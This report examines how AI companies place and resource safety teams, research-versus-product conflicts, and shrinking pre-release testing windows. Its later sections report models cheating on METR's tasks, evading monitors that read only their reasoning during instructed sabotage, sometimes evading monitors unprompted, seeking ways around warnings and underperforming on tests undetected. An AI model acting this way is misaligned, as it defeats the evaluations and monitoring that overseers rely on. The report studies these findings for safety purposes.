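David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned that autumn and argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) carried Bloomberg's report of the resignation. A new reporting line does not address this criticism. Safety staff who work beside the model builders may learn of errors sooner, but if the company works by making errors and then correcting them, some will still reach the public.

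### Google's moves in and out of DeepMind

In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In *Building for our AI future*, he also said he expected the changes to clarify responsibilities and strengthen the feedback between models, products and users.

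Google had recently moved other responsibility staff to its central Trust and Safety team, which fights abuse of the company's services. According to WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, they included 90% of a central group of about 30 people who reviewed the company's AI projects, while the other 10% stayed where they were. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Some of WIRED's sources said nobody had told them how reviews against Google's AI principles would work after the move. A company spokesperson declined to explain this but called the change a sign of Google's commitment to responsible AI.

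In August 2026, an internal email seen by the Wall Street Journal's Erin Woo announced that DeepMind's responsibility unit of about 90 people would join Google's global affairs department. The unit tests whether Google's models could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm and studies how chatbots affect the people who use them, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Google planned the transfer for early September, as part of a wider reorganisation.

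Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. This argument has some merit, because Google puts its models into many products and staff who work together can apply one standard to all of them. A team inside DeepMind may know Gemini very well but know much less about the products built on it.

Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reported a concern that the team would find it harder to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

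The unit's two kinds of work probably depend on DeepMind to different degrees. People who test for weapons risks need unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and engineers who can explain odd results. Losing touch with the Gemini teams would quickly hurt their work. Those who study chatbots' psychological effects need users and usage data, much of which exists only after launch. They may do nearly as well outside DeepMind if global affairs lets them publish results the company dislikes.

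### How many people do this work?

Reports give headcounts for several of these groups, but each reporter or former employee counted something different.

| Group | People | Date | Who the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google unit leaving DeepMind | About 90 | August 2026 | Weapons-risk testers and researchers on chatbots' effects, but not the research groups staying in DeepMind |
| OpenAI mission alignment | 7 | Early 2026 | Staff who promoted the company's mission |
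| OpenAI staff working on AGI safety | About 30, falling to about 16 | 2024 | People working on long-term risks, but not those focused on current products |
| OpenAI Superalignment | About 25 | May 2024 | One research team |
| Google's central AI reviewers | About 30 | Early 2024 | People who reviewed projects across the company |

The figures for AGI safety are the estimate of one former employee, Kokotajlo, whom Goldman (2024) interviewed for *Exodus at OpenAI*. Kokotajlo thought people had left one by one, "just people sort of individually giving up". Goldman did name eight of those who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike. OpenAI's total safety staff could have grown over the same months if it was hiring people to test current models.

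Only the Google figure is recent, and it can't be used as a total for Google's safety research. It also combines people who run launch tests with people who study longer-term questions, so it doesn't show how many have time for research that no launch requires. Counting will be even harder at OpenAI now that staff in several groups share the Preparedness work. Someone who spends two days a week on biological risk could count as one safety researcher, as 40% of one, or as none.

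### Closeness and independence

People usually argue for putting safety staff near model builders so that they learn of problems early, or for keeping them apart so that they can speak freely. The evidence that working nearby helps staff learn of problems early is fairly strong. Rakova and colleagues note that auditors inside a company can use data that outsiders can't get and can finish before a release. With Astra, for example, OpenAI had the early hacking results four weeks before launch, when it could still put safeguards in place.

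That happened within a month of the July merger, but this evidence alone doesn't show that the merger caused it. OpenAI's safety framework already required safeguards for a model at the Critical level, and the company had tested earlier models during development under the old structure. The Hugging Face break-in had also just given everyone at OpenAI a reason to take hacking seriously.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a good example of independent research from outside the company. It found misbehaviour in Astra that OpenAI's own comparable test had not shown, though different test designs may explain much of the gap. The institute's staff don't depend on OpenAI for their jobs, which gives them an independence that no department inside a company can have.

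Researchers who work apart from the model builders aren't necessarily independent. Google's staff expected to lose both access and independence when they moved, because their new department has its own interest in how the company looks to governments. Researchers who report to someone else can face similar pressure. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what people could publish about the risks of AGI. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

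A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how much close working relationships depend on trust. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on some of its most sensitive problems. Korbak had helped investigate why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and had been the technical contact for METR, an external evaluator, in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Wang had co-led the work on safety cases, and Balesni had worked on alignment tests.

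In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's oversight bodies that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak up or work with outside experts. They denied leaking a story to the press and said they had followed the rules as they stood while OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation. OpenAI defended the firings as a response to a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The public accounts don't settle who is right.

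Either way, the three researchers were right to ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A company has good reason to protect its secrets, but if researchers have to guess where the limits are, the cautious ones will keep concerns to themselves, and the company will lose much of the benefit of having them close to its models.

A company could give researchers access without giving the model builders control over them. It could seat its risk testers beside the people training a model, have an executive outside research decide their pay and promotion, and let them take an objection straight to a board committee. The executive running model development could still disagree with them, but could not quietly dismiss the objection. This would also bring the company closer to the veto that came out of Rakova and colleagues' workshop.

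Older research on business ethics and privacy gives this mixed arrangement some support. Rakova and colleagues cite a 1999 analysis of ethics programmes at Fortune 1000 companies, in which Weaver and others found that central principles had to spread into managers' ordinary practice to succeed. They also cite Bamberger and Mulligan, who studied corporate privacy and recommended putting it on the board's agenda, appointing a specialist to work across departments, and building expertise in each business unit. Their recommendations resemble a central office with representatives, plus a route to the board.

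Bamberger and Mulligan also found that broadly worded privacy rules could give in-house specialists more influence, because companies had to rely on the specialists' judgement about what the rules required. This may apply only partly to AI, because a frontier model can change more in a month of training than a company's handling of customer records does in a year. AI specialists therefore need faster access to the models they are judging.

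The reorganisations of 2026 don't show that one placement works better than another, because other things changed at the same time. OpenAI changed its reporting lines while replacing its head of safety, tightening security and preparing a much more capable model, and Google's transfer was part of a wider overhaul. A fair comparison would need to record when safety staff first tested each model, what they objected to, and which objections executives overruled. There is still a fairly strong case for keeping the staff who test for weapons and hacking risks close to model development, since they need access that other departments can't easily supply, but a much weaker one for giving the head of model development the final say on their findings.

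## Why do research and product teams come into conflict?

Research and product teams usually come into conflict because responsible AI work needs time, staff or money that the next release also needs, not because product teams object to the work in principle. In their August 2026 review of 161 studies of practitioners, Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 mentioned companies giving responsible AI lower priority than other AI development.

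Many of the people in these studies apply research to products rather than publish it. They test models for bias, work out how to explain a model's decisions to users, or review features before launch.

### What the 161 studies found

Many of the studies describe severely understaffed teams. Companies hire few designers, user researchers and policy specialists for responsible AI, and those jobs are often insecure. Companies also tend to assign software engineers and data scientists to the main models first, which leaves little technical capacity for fairness tests. Responsible AI staff fill the gaps by working beyond their job descriptions, which many studies cite as a major cause of burnout.

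Staff also have to fit their tests into schedules and budgets that model developers or product teams set. In two studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said they had run only surface-level bias checks, though they could have done deeper analysis with more time. Leaders often pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners said colleagues avoided responsible AI for these reasons and chose work with better resources. Startups had even more difficulty because they were often trying to survive and had no dedicated team.

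The review also records progress. In the earlier studies, a fairness test usually depended on one motivated employee or followed a public scandal. Since 2023, more companies have had regular testing procedures and specialists such as responsible AI engineers, designers and policy analysts. Many practitioners in the older studies had never heard of tools like Microsoft's Fairlearn, which helps developers measure whether a model treats groups of people differently. In recent studies, many use such tools and adapt them to their own products. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

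This progress is consistent with the complaints about priority, because a company can have a standard bias test and still give its staff too little time to run it properly.

The review found that testers often lack training for their work, which causes some of the difficulty. In one study, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, which often fails because other details can indicate a person's sex. In another, they ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one measured. Product managers have good reason to doubt results like these.

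The figure of 120 counts papers that mention a problem, so it doesn't measure how many companies have it or how badly. Interviews were the main method. 106 of the papers used them, with an average of 27 participants, and only two papers reported controlled experiments. Most participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom. The review gives two different figures for the American share, but the United States ranks first on both. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Most of the research concerns older predictive systems, such as credit scoring, and very little of it examines work inside frontier developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the setting well, but their employer has a stake in it.

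People who agree to an interview about obstacles at work will probably describe some. But this selection effect probably doesn't fully explain why the same complaint appears in studies from 2019 to 2025, across many kinds of company and job. The interviews are most useful for showing how the conflict arises.

### The product manager decides

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

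Interviewees generally found product teams friendly. But product managers controlled the time, people and money, while ethics staff usually had no authority to require a change. Ethics staff had to win over one team after another, which is why Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs". One interviewee would find out who had the most influence in a product team before presenting any results. Another described having to message engineers often enough to get the work done but not so often as to annoy them. Whether a team fixed a fault could therefore depend on who was in it.

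Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director outside the ethics teams who had never consulted the company's fairness team. The director said that small teams could not keep auditing every product, and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the director's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Product teams often asked for advice after training a model and shortly before its planned release. By then, they had to rush to follow even a sensible recommendation. According to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an account of the same research, ethics staff sometimes asked for a delay to fix a problem, and the manager in charge refused. Auditors seem to face similar resistance. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations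 that nobody carried out.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) found much the same in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, which draws on interviews with 26 US-based AI ethics professionals at eight technology companies. One scientist, who joined a major launch to help reduce its risks, recalled being told, with three months until shipping, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Such procedures gave ethics staff more influence, because product teams expected a review and had to think about possible harms beforehand, but the product team still usually made the final decision.

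Ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because a fix may remove a feature or require new data, while a measurement can leave plans unchanged. At one company, ethics staff wanted a generative AI product to block certain sensitive requests and answers that people might misuse. The product team saw the ability to handle these requests as an exciting feature to sell. It kept the feature but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system.

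Deadlines also favour quick fixes over good ones. Product teams typically worked towards goals between two weeks and three months away, while ethics staff wanted to plan much further ahead. One company introduced a blocklist across all its systems before public demonstrations of its new products, and some of those systems broke. Staff working on generative AI said that people inside the company had known about some of the problems that dominated the news after a release, but fixing them had not been a priority.

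Product managers have a case too, because they have to weigh a possible harm against cost, usefulness and customers' needs, while the tester may be looking at only one of these. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees thought that product managers should make the final decision. One agreed with releasing a new technology as openly experimental, because users would expect mistakes. This approach is reasonable when mistakes are small and easy to reverse, but much harder to defend when they hurt people who never chose to use the product.

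### Who pays for a fault?

A launch decision can be sensible for the company and bad for everyone else. Suppose a ten-day delay for testing would cost a company $20 million. The product has a 2% chance of having a serious fault, and the tests would catch half of such faults, so the delay has a 1% chance of preventing the harm. The fault would cost the company $500 million in lost business and compensation, but the total cost to society, including the company, would be $10 billion.

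| | For the company | For society |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fault | $500 million | $10 billion |
| Chance that the delay prevents it | 1% | 1% |
| Value of the delay | $5 million | $100 million |
| Cost of the delay | $20 million | $20 million |
| Net result | $15 million loss | $80 million gain |

Managers who consider only the company's money will launch on time, even if they are careful and estimate the risk correctly. A safety researcher who wants the delay can agree with them about every number in the table but still disagree with the decision, because the researcher also counts losses that fall on people outside the company.

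(The example leaves out what customers lose by waiting. If that came to more than $80 million, launching on time would be better for society too.)

Suppose the company faces the same choice 100 times and always delays, spending $2 billion in total. On average, two of the products have a serious fault and the tests catch one, which saves society $10 billion. The other 99 delays prevent nothing. People in the company will see those 99 late launches, and may never learn how bad the fault they avoided would have been.

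The company's answer would change if it bore at least $2 billion of the harm, or a fifth of the total, because the delay would then pay for itself. It would also change if the delay, at $2 million a day, were two and a half days or less, provided that the shorter tests were just as good at catching faults. Starting tests earlier in development could shorten the delay without cutting any tests.

### Harms without a number

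Companies don't know the exact chance of a serious fault. The product team can often estimate what a delay would cost, while the researcher may have only a plausible account of how someone could get hurt.

One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had interned at a large technology company that made its money from keeping users engaged. The intern's team wanted to reduce harm by slowing down some of what users could do, but it had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by making the change. To show this, the team had to link activity on the platform to particular bad events in the world, using data systems built for other purposes. The intern never saw anyone produce evidence that strong, so the company kept favouring engagement.

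Product teams win most arguments when only research teams have to prove their claims. Product teams' forecasts about revenue and users are sometimes wrong too, but they use measures the company already tracks. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said a possible harm could not compete with a promise to improve the company's main measure by a certain percentage this year. They also had trouble showing what a successful fix had prevented, which made it harder to keep their funding.

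Engineers who were willing to help often wanted a numerical target. When one ethics worker recommended fairness tools, engineers asked whether the model needed to score 80% or 85%. The law often set no standard, and the answer depended on what fairness meant for that product.

Some staff invent scores so that they can take part in the discussion. For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) held interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. One product manager had begun scoring models from 1 to 10, giving low marks to those that lacked any analysis of fairness or explanation of their results. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the manager said. Others used similar scores but worried that the scores left out much of what mattered. For instance, a model could score well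 for equal error rates and still describe one group in demeaning terms.

Product teams may also overestimate the downsides of a fix. Ali and colleagues' interviewees often encountered the belief that making a model fairer would make it less accurate. One, who worked in trust and safety, said this had not happened in practice. That is one person's experience, and the trade-off can be real, but a company can test for it in a particular model instead of assuming it exists.

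### Rewards and reorganisations

Companies usually judge employees on measures such as revenue, monthly users and launch dates. An engineer who spends two weeks on a fairness problem may therefore have less to show at the next review, even if the work improved the product. Most of the organisations in Deng, Yildirim and colleagues' study left fairness work out of annual staff evaluations.

Much responsible AI work happened in people's spare time. A machine-learning engineer at a small consultancy kept getting the same questions about fairness, so she wrote her colleagues a guide outside her normal duties. It became standard reading for new employees. Keeping it up to date sometimes took several major revisions in a week, and managers usually overlooked that effort. The engineer, a woman of color, also felt uncomfortable lecturing everyone about why fairness mattered.

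Raising an objection can be risky as well as unrewarded. One person who had started a company's AI ethics work left because the job might require blowing the whistle on a fault near launch, with no protection. Ali and colleagues report that people from marginalised backgrounds often felt this pressure more strongly. They were also among those most committed to the work, partly because they had experienced discrimination.

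When a company reorganises its teams, as OpenAI and Google did in 2026, staff can also lose the relationships that gave them influence. An intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried, which made it harder to avoid repeating their projects. Ahlawat and colleagues heard of models that nobody fully understood because the original developers had left and the documentation was poor. Ethics staff at those companies had to find out what a model did before they could test it.

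Frequent reorganisation probably harms ethics teams more than product teams. A new product manager still has authority over the launch, but a new ethics worker may have only colleagues' goodwill to rely on, and that takes time to earn.

### What has worked

For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson asked 16 practitioners at 13 companies, in industries such as finance, health care and manufacturing, what had persuaded their employers to take responsible AI more seriously. Two of the three authors worked for a business in the responsible AI field.

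Some tactics succeeded by convincing managers that a fault would cost the company more. Every interviewee mentioned fear of bad publicity, and several kept examples of other companies' failures ready for meetings. One called this "the most effective thing". Legal risk was also persuasive. An interviewee in Ahlawat and colleagues' study said that if one lawyer called something a legal requirement, no amount of disagreement from executives would matter. Customers could have a similar effect, especially at banks, which lose business when people stop trusting them.

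Ethics staff also gained influence during a crisis, when the company wanted a problem fixed quickly. An engineer working on information reliability built a way to distinguish types of sensitive content during high-risk periods, such as elections. That work later led to a broader project that continued after the emergency, but this kind of influence depends on something going wrong first.

Other tactics made the work less burdensome or irritating for product teams. One practitioner persuaded teams to delay deployment by a fixed number of weeks, during which they had to show they were working on the problem. Teams accepted this more readily because they knew when the delay would end. But a team could make an honest effort and still release a harmful product. Another practitioner offered teams less compliance paperwork if they could show they were already dealing with responsible AI concerns.

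A data scientist in Deng, Yildirim and colleagues' study tried several times to introduce a fairness checklist, but the company refused each time. A colleague then suggested adding its questions to the privacy assessment that every product team already had to complete before a launch. This worked, and people from other teams began asking how they could help. The data scientist still wanted a separate fairness review in the long run. Privacy and fairness can conflict, because testing whether a model treats groups equally may require personal data that privacy rules discourage companies from collecting.

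Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when they joined a project at the design stage. But joining every project that early would waste a lot of time. A practitioner in finance told Wang and colleagues that about 80% of the models their teams worked on were trials that never reached customers. Stanford HAI describes a sensible compromise that some companies use. The product team fills in an impact assessment early, and ethics staff work on the project from start to finish only if it has a sensitive use, such as bail decisions, and could treat some groups unfairly.

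The choice of words can also matter. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Wang and colleagues found that numbers worked best alongside a story about what had happened to a user. Decision-makers could see the size of the problem from the numbers, and the story helped them understand why it mattered.

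All these tactics work best for problems that the company already has some reason to fix. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version of a product that a team is willing to release. A product manager told them that work to fix an unfair result had virtually no chance if it would clearly hurt the product and there was no near-term legal risk. An engineer wanted to improve local civic information on a social network, but the product team resisted because it made up so little of the site's content. Several people interviewed by Ali and colleagues described a feature that should not have used AI at all, advice that is difficult to present as a way of improving the AI.

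Ali's proposals would give ethics staff more formal power. Companies would require reviews at the start of development, let ethics teams insist on important fixes before release, and reward product teams that cooperate. Some interviewees suggested bonuses for making a product less biased or for cancelling one with a serious fault. Ali acknowledges that reviews could turn into box-ticking. But in the $20 million example, tact would not make the delay profitable for the company, so someone would need either the authority to require the delay or a way to make the company pay for more of the harm.

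These interviews show what practitioners believe won them time, staff or a change to a product, but none measured whether the tactics made products safer. Ahlawat and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both did their interviews in 2023, when technology companies were cutting jobs or pausing hiring. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants were laid off before or after they took part. Companies may have been more generous at other times.

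### Disputes over publishing

Researchers and companies can also disagree about who should hear of a problem. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees worked for a company that did responsible AI work but kept quiet about it, because it feared that journalists would criticise whatever it had done. Another worried about lawsuits, because even a weak case might force a company to hand over internal documents that could embarrass it. That gives a company a reason not to publish a bad result, and possibly not to run the test.

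In the best-known dispute over a paper, Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google, left the company in 2020 after managers objected to a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its publication standards and that it had accepted Gebru's resignation. Gebru said the company had fired her. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed still mentioned the case as a warning.

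The public disputes at OpenAI in 2026 were about criticism of its release practices and contact with outside evaluators. David Robinson says he led the writing of the safety reports for the company's major launches. When he resigned that autumn, he criticised its trial-and-error approach and warned that the failures were growing as AI became more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). This reply doesn't address Robinson's main point, which was about the release method itself. A safety report on one model would also have been an awkward place to make that argument, because it is meant to describe the model.

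The three safety researchers OpenAI fired disagreed with the company about what they could share. OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers said working with external safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*.

Neither case is evidence that OpenAI blocked a paper. But unclear rules about sensitive information can also discourage publication, since almost any bad test result is sensitive before a launch. A company could list in advance its reasons for withholding findings, such as the risk of helping attackers, and have someone outside the product team decide on each paper by a fixed deadline. Researchers would then know what they could publish, and managers would need a better reason than embarrassment to hold back a result.

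## How much time does testing get before a release?

In 2025 and 2026, external evaluators usually had about a week to test a new frontier model before its release, and some had only three days. Testers of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had up to six months. Companies try to compensate for the shorter testing periods with automated tests, early access to unfinished models and corrections after release, but these measures work much better for some faults than for others.

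### Testing windows since GPT-4

Companies and evaluators disclose some testing windows in system cards and test reports. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles figures up to April 2026, which its author, miclchen, researched with an AI model and spot-checked. The table adds GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, and a longer project in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse. The dates for that project come from an OpenAI statement reposted by brainai-pro.pages.dev as *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). An "early" version is a checkpoint from before the final model.

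| Model | Release | Outside testers | Time before release | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Experts recruited from August 2022 | Reportedly up to six months | Not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" | February checkpoint |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months | Several early versions |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Not stated |
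| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Early |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | Not stated |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Not stated |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Early at first |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | AISI, on biological safeguards | From May onwards | Special versions, in repeated rounds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | 7 days | Early |
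| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Early at first |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two early versions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | METR | Not disclosed | Final |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Not stated |

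Testing windows shrank most between GPT-4 and the models of late 2024. Since then they have varied a lot, with no clear trend. Companies disclose no window for many models, so the table may not be representative.

Some entries also overstate the time available for testing. AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its release, which left less than seven days for tests. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming.

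Evaluators sometimes decide that the time before a release is too short for useful testing. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo expected that the necessary experiments would take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests a testing window of at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most serious risks. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, which would just meet that standard if the access lasted until launch day. AISI's work on GPT-5 clearly exceeded it. The 2026 windows of known length were all much shorter than four weeks.

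#### Testing inside the company

Companies say even less about how long their own staff test a model. Those staff can start testing during training, so the testing period has no obvious start. Astra came out four weeks after OpenAI first warned about the model's hacking abilities.

GPT-4o shows why internal and external testing need separate figures. Outside red-teamers had early versions from March 2024, about two and a half months before the launch, and continued testing until late June. But OpenAI's safety team reportedly had a week or less for its own pre-launch tests. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, the company sent launch party invitations before those tests began, and one source said, "We basically failed at the process."

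(Microsoft's red team is harder to place. More than 70 of its experts spent several weeks on GPT-5, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so the table leaves them out.)

#### The dispute over o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3 before its planned release. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved said that tests were less thorough, that resources were too few, and that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One person who knew the testing process called the approach "reckless".

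OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR had at least 15 days with o3, so not every tester had less than a week. The Financial Times' sources may have been describing other groups or other kinds of test. Still, METR had the longest known testing period and also found it short, describing it as "only three weeks".

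### Releases every few weeks

The time between releases has also been shrinking. Anthropic made seven major releases in 2025, according to techtrenches.dev's *When Announcements Replace Innovation*. The first came on February 24 and the next on May 22, 87 days later. The gaps after that were 75, 55 and 16 days.

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available on July 9, 2026, and released Astra eight weeks later. Google DeepMind released models faster that autumn. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

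A company can release models often without shortening its testing windows if it tests several models at once. If Google gave each of those four models the four weeks that the EU code suggests, it would need 16 weeks of testing for every seven weeks of releases, so two or three models would be under test at any time. A company with enough staff could do this, but an outside group with one team of specialists would struggle, especially if three or four companies asked for its help in the same month.

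METR's capacity does not seem to have kept pace with releases. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists six evaluation reports done with a developer's cooperation in 2025 and only two in 2026, the later one in September. METR also ran two broader risk assessment exercises in 2026, so it has not simply been doing less work.

Competitors also tend to launch around the same time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came out on the same day, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 two days before Astra came out. A company that takes an extra month to test may therefore lose customers to a rival's newer model.

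### What can testers find in a week?

A person familiar with GPT-4's testing told the Financial Times that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only two months into the process, so testers given one week would have missed them.

A simple model gives a sense of how much time matters. Suppose that testers have the same chance of finding a particular fault on each day of testing, and that they would need T days on average to find it. The probability that they find it within t days is

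P = 1 − exp(−t/T)

Here exp(−t/T) is the chance that the fault is still undiscovered after t days. If T is 60 days, testers have an 11% chance of finding the fault in a week and a 95% chance in 180 days. If doubling the testing effort halves T to 30 days, the chance of finding the fault in a week rises to 21%.

| Testing window | T = 60 days | T = 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5% | 10% |
| 7 days | 11% | 21% |
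| 28 days | 37% | 61% |
| 180 days | 95% | More than 99% |

To have the same 95% chance in one week instead of 180 days, the company would need almost 26 times the effort.

This is an illustration, since nobody has measured T for a frontier model. The GPT-4 story makes 60 days plausible for some faults, but it is one person's account. The formula also assumes that the daily chance stays constant, whereas testers may need a week to learn how a model behaves and may run out of ideas later. Doubling the effort halves T only if the extra testers search in new places, and it can't speed up laboratory tests that have to wait for cells to grow.

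The assumption of a single T is the most misleading. Suppose half the faults in a model take two days to find on average and the other half take 200. In a week, testers would probably find 97% of the easy faults but only 3% of the hard ones. They could show the product team a long list of results while nearly all the hard faults remained.

A week without findings proves even less. Suppose testers initially think there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious fault that would take an average of 60 days to find. Seven days of finding nothing should lower their estimate only to 9%. After 180 days without findings, it would be about 0.6%. Apollo was therefore right not to draw conclusions from its three days with Astra.

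### Automated tests

OpenAI's answer in 2025 was that automation lets testers do more in less time, and this has become more convincing since. An automated attacker can run overnight and try thousands of variations on one idea. OpenAI also tries every known jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules) on each new model. These regression tests take little time and catch old faults that return. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

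Testing a model with the same automated attacker used in its training may only measure how well the model has learned that attacker's patterns. To check for this, OpenAI generated half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests with an attacker it had not used in training. Astra still refused most of those prompts. This is better evidence than a test with the training attacker alone, though both attackers came from the same company.

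OpenAI also simulated Astra's use before releasing it. Researchers had Astra do more than 54,000 coding tasks based on OpenAI employees' real work, and an automated system flagged misbehaviour. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each task, the review would take about 9,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI acknowledges that customers use the model differently from its staff.

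Researchers can also create new tests quickly. After Astra had finished training, OpenAI built a test of whether a model respects a warning or looks for another way to do what the warning forbids. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the warning in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations had low stakes, and the test left out other safeguards. Still, OpenAI had little time left to find out why Astra looked for ways around warnings.

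#### AI systems as safety researchers

AI systems now do a good deal of safety research. They invent attacks, play difficult users, grade answers and read other models' reasoning. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI reviewer to read the model's reasoning. The reviewer detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

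A year later, OpenAI tested how well AI monitors could catch Astra doing something harmful. Researchers told Astra to secretly sabotage a simulated copy of the company's systems while working on an ordinary coding task. Astra almost never evaded a specialised monitor that could read all its actions and reasoning, but it evaded monitors that saw only its written reasoning much more often. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to give the sabotage its highest priority, the level that alerts the security team.

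These results strongly support letting AI do much of the reading, but they also show how that can go wrong. When researchers tell Astra to do badly on a test, it can do so without being caught, even by a monitor designed to detect deliberate underperformance. A model that did this without being told to could make a dangerous ability look weak. OpenAI says its evidence comes largely from tests where researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, though it also saw some cases where Astra tried to evade a monitor simply because it knew about the monitor.

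People still have to check automated test results. In one OpenAI test, the monitor seemed to miss some violations. Researchers read those cases and found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the AI system that graded it, and that Astra had not hidden anything.

METR (2026) ran into a similar problem when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, the estimate was about 11 hours. It rose to 71 hours when METR left those attempts out, and to more than 270 when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

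More time would have helped METR repair its tasks, but that probably wouldn't have been enough. METR's larger worry is that future models will misbehave less in tests because they have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

### Tests on earlier versions

GPT-4o's red-teamers got more than two months because they started before the model was finished. OpenAI also gave outside groups early checkpoints of GPT-5. But a former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that testing one version and releasing another was bad practice. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

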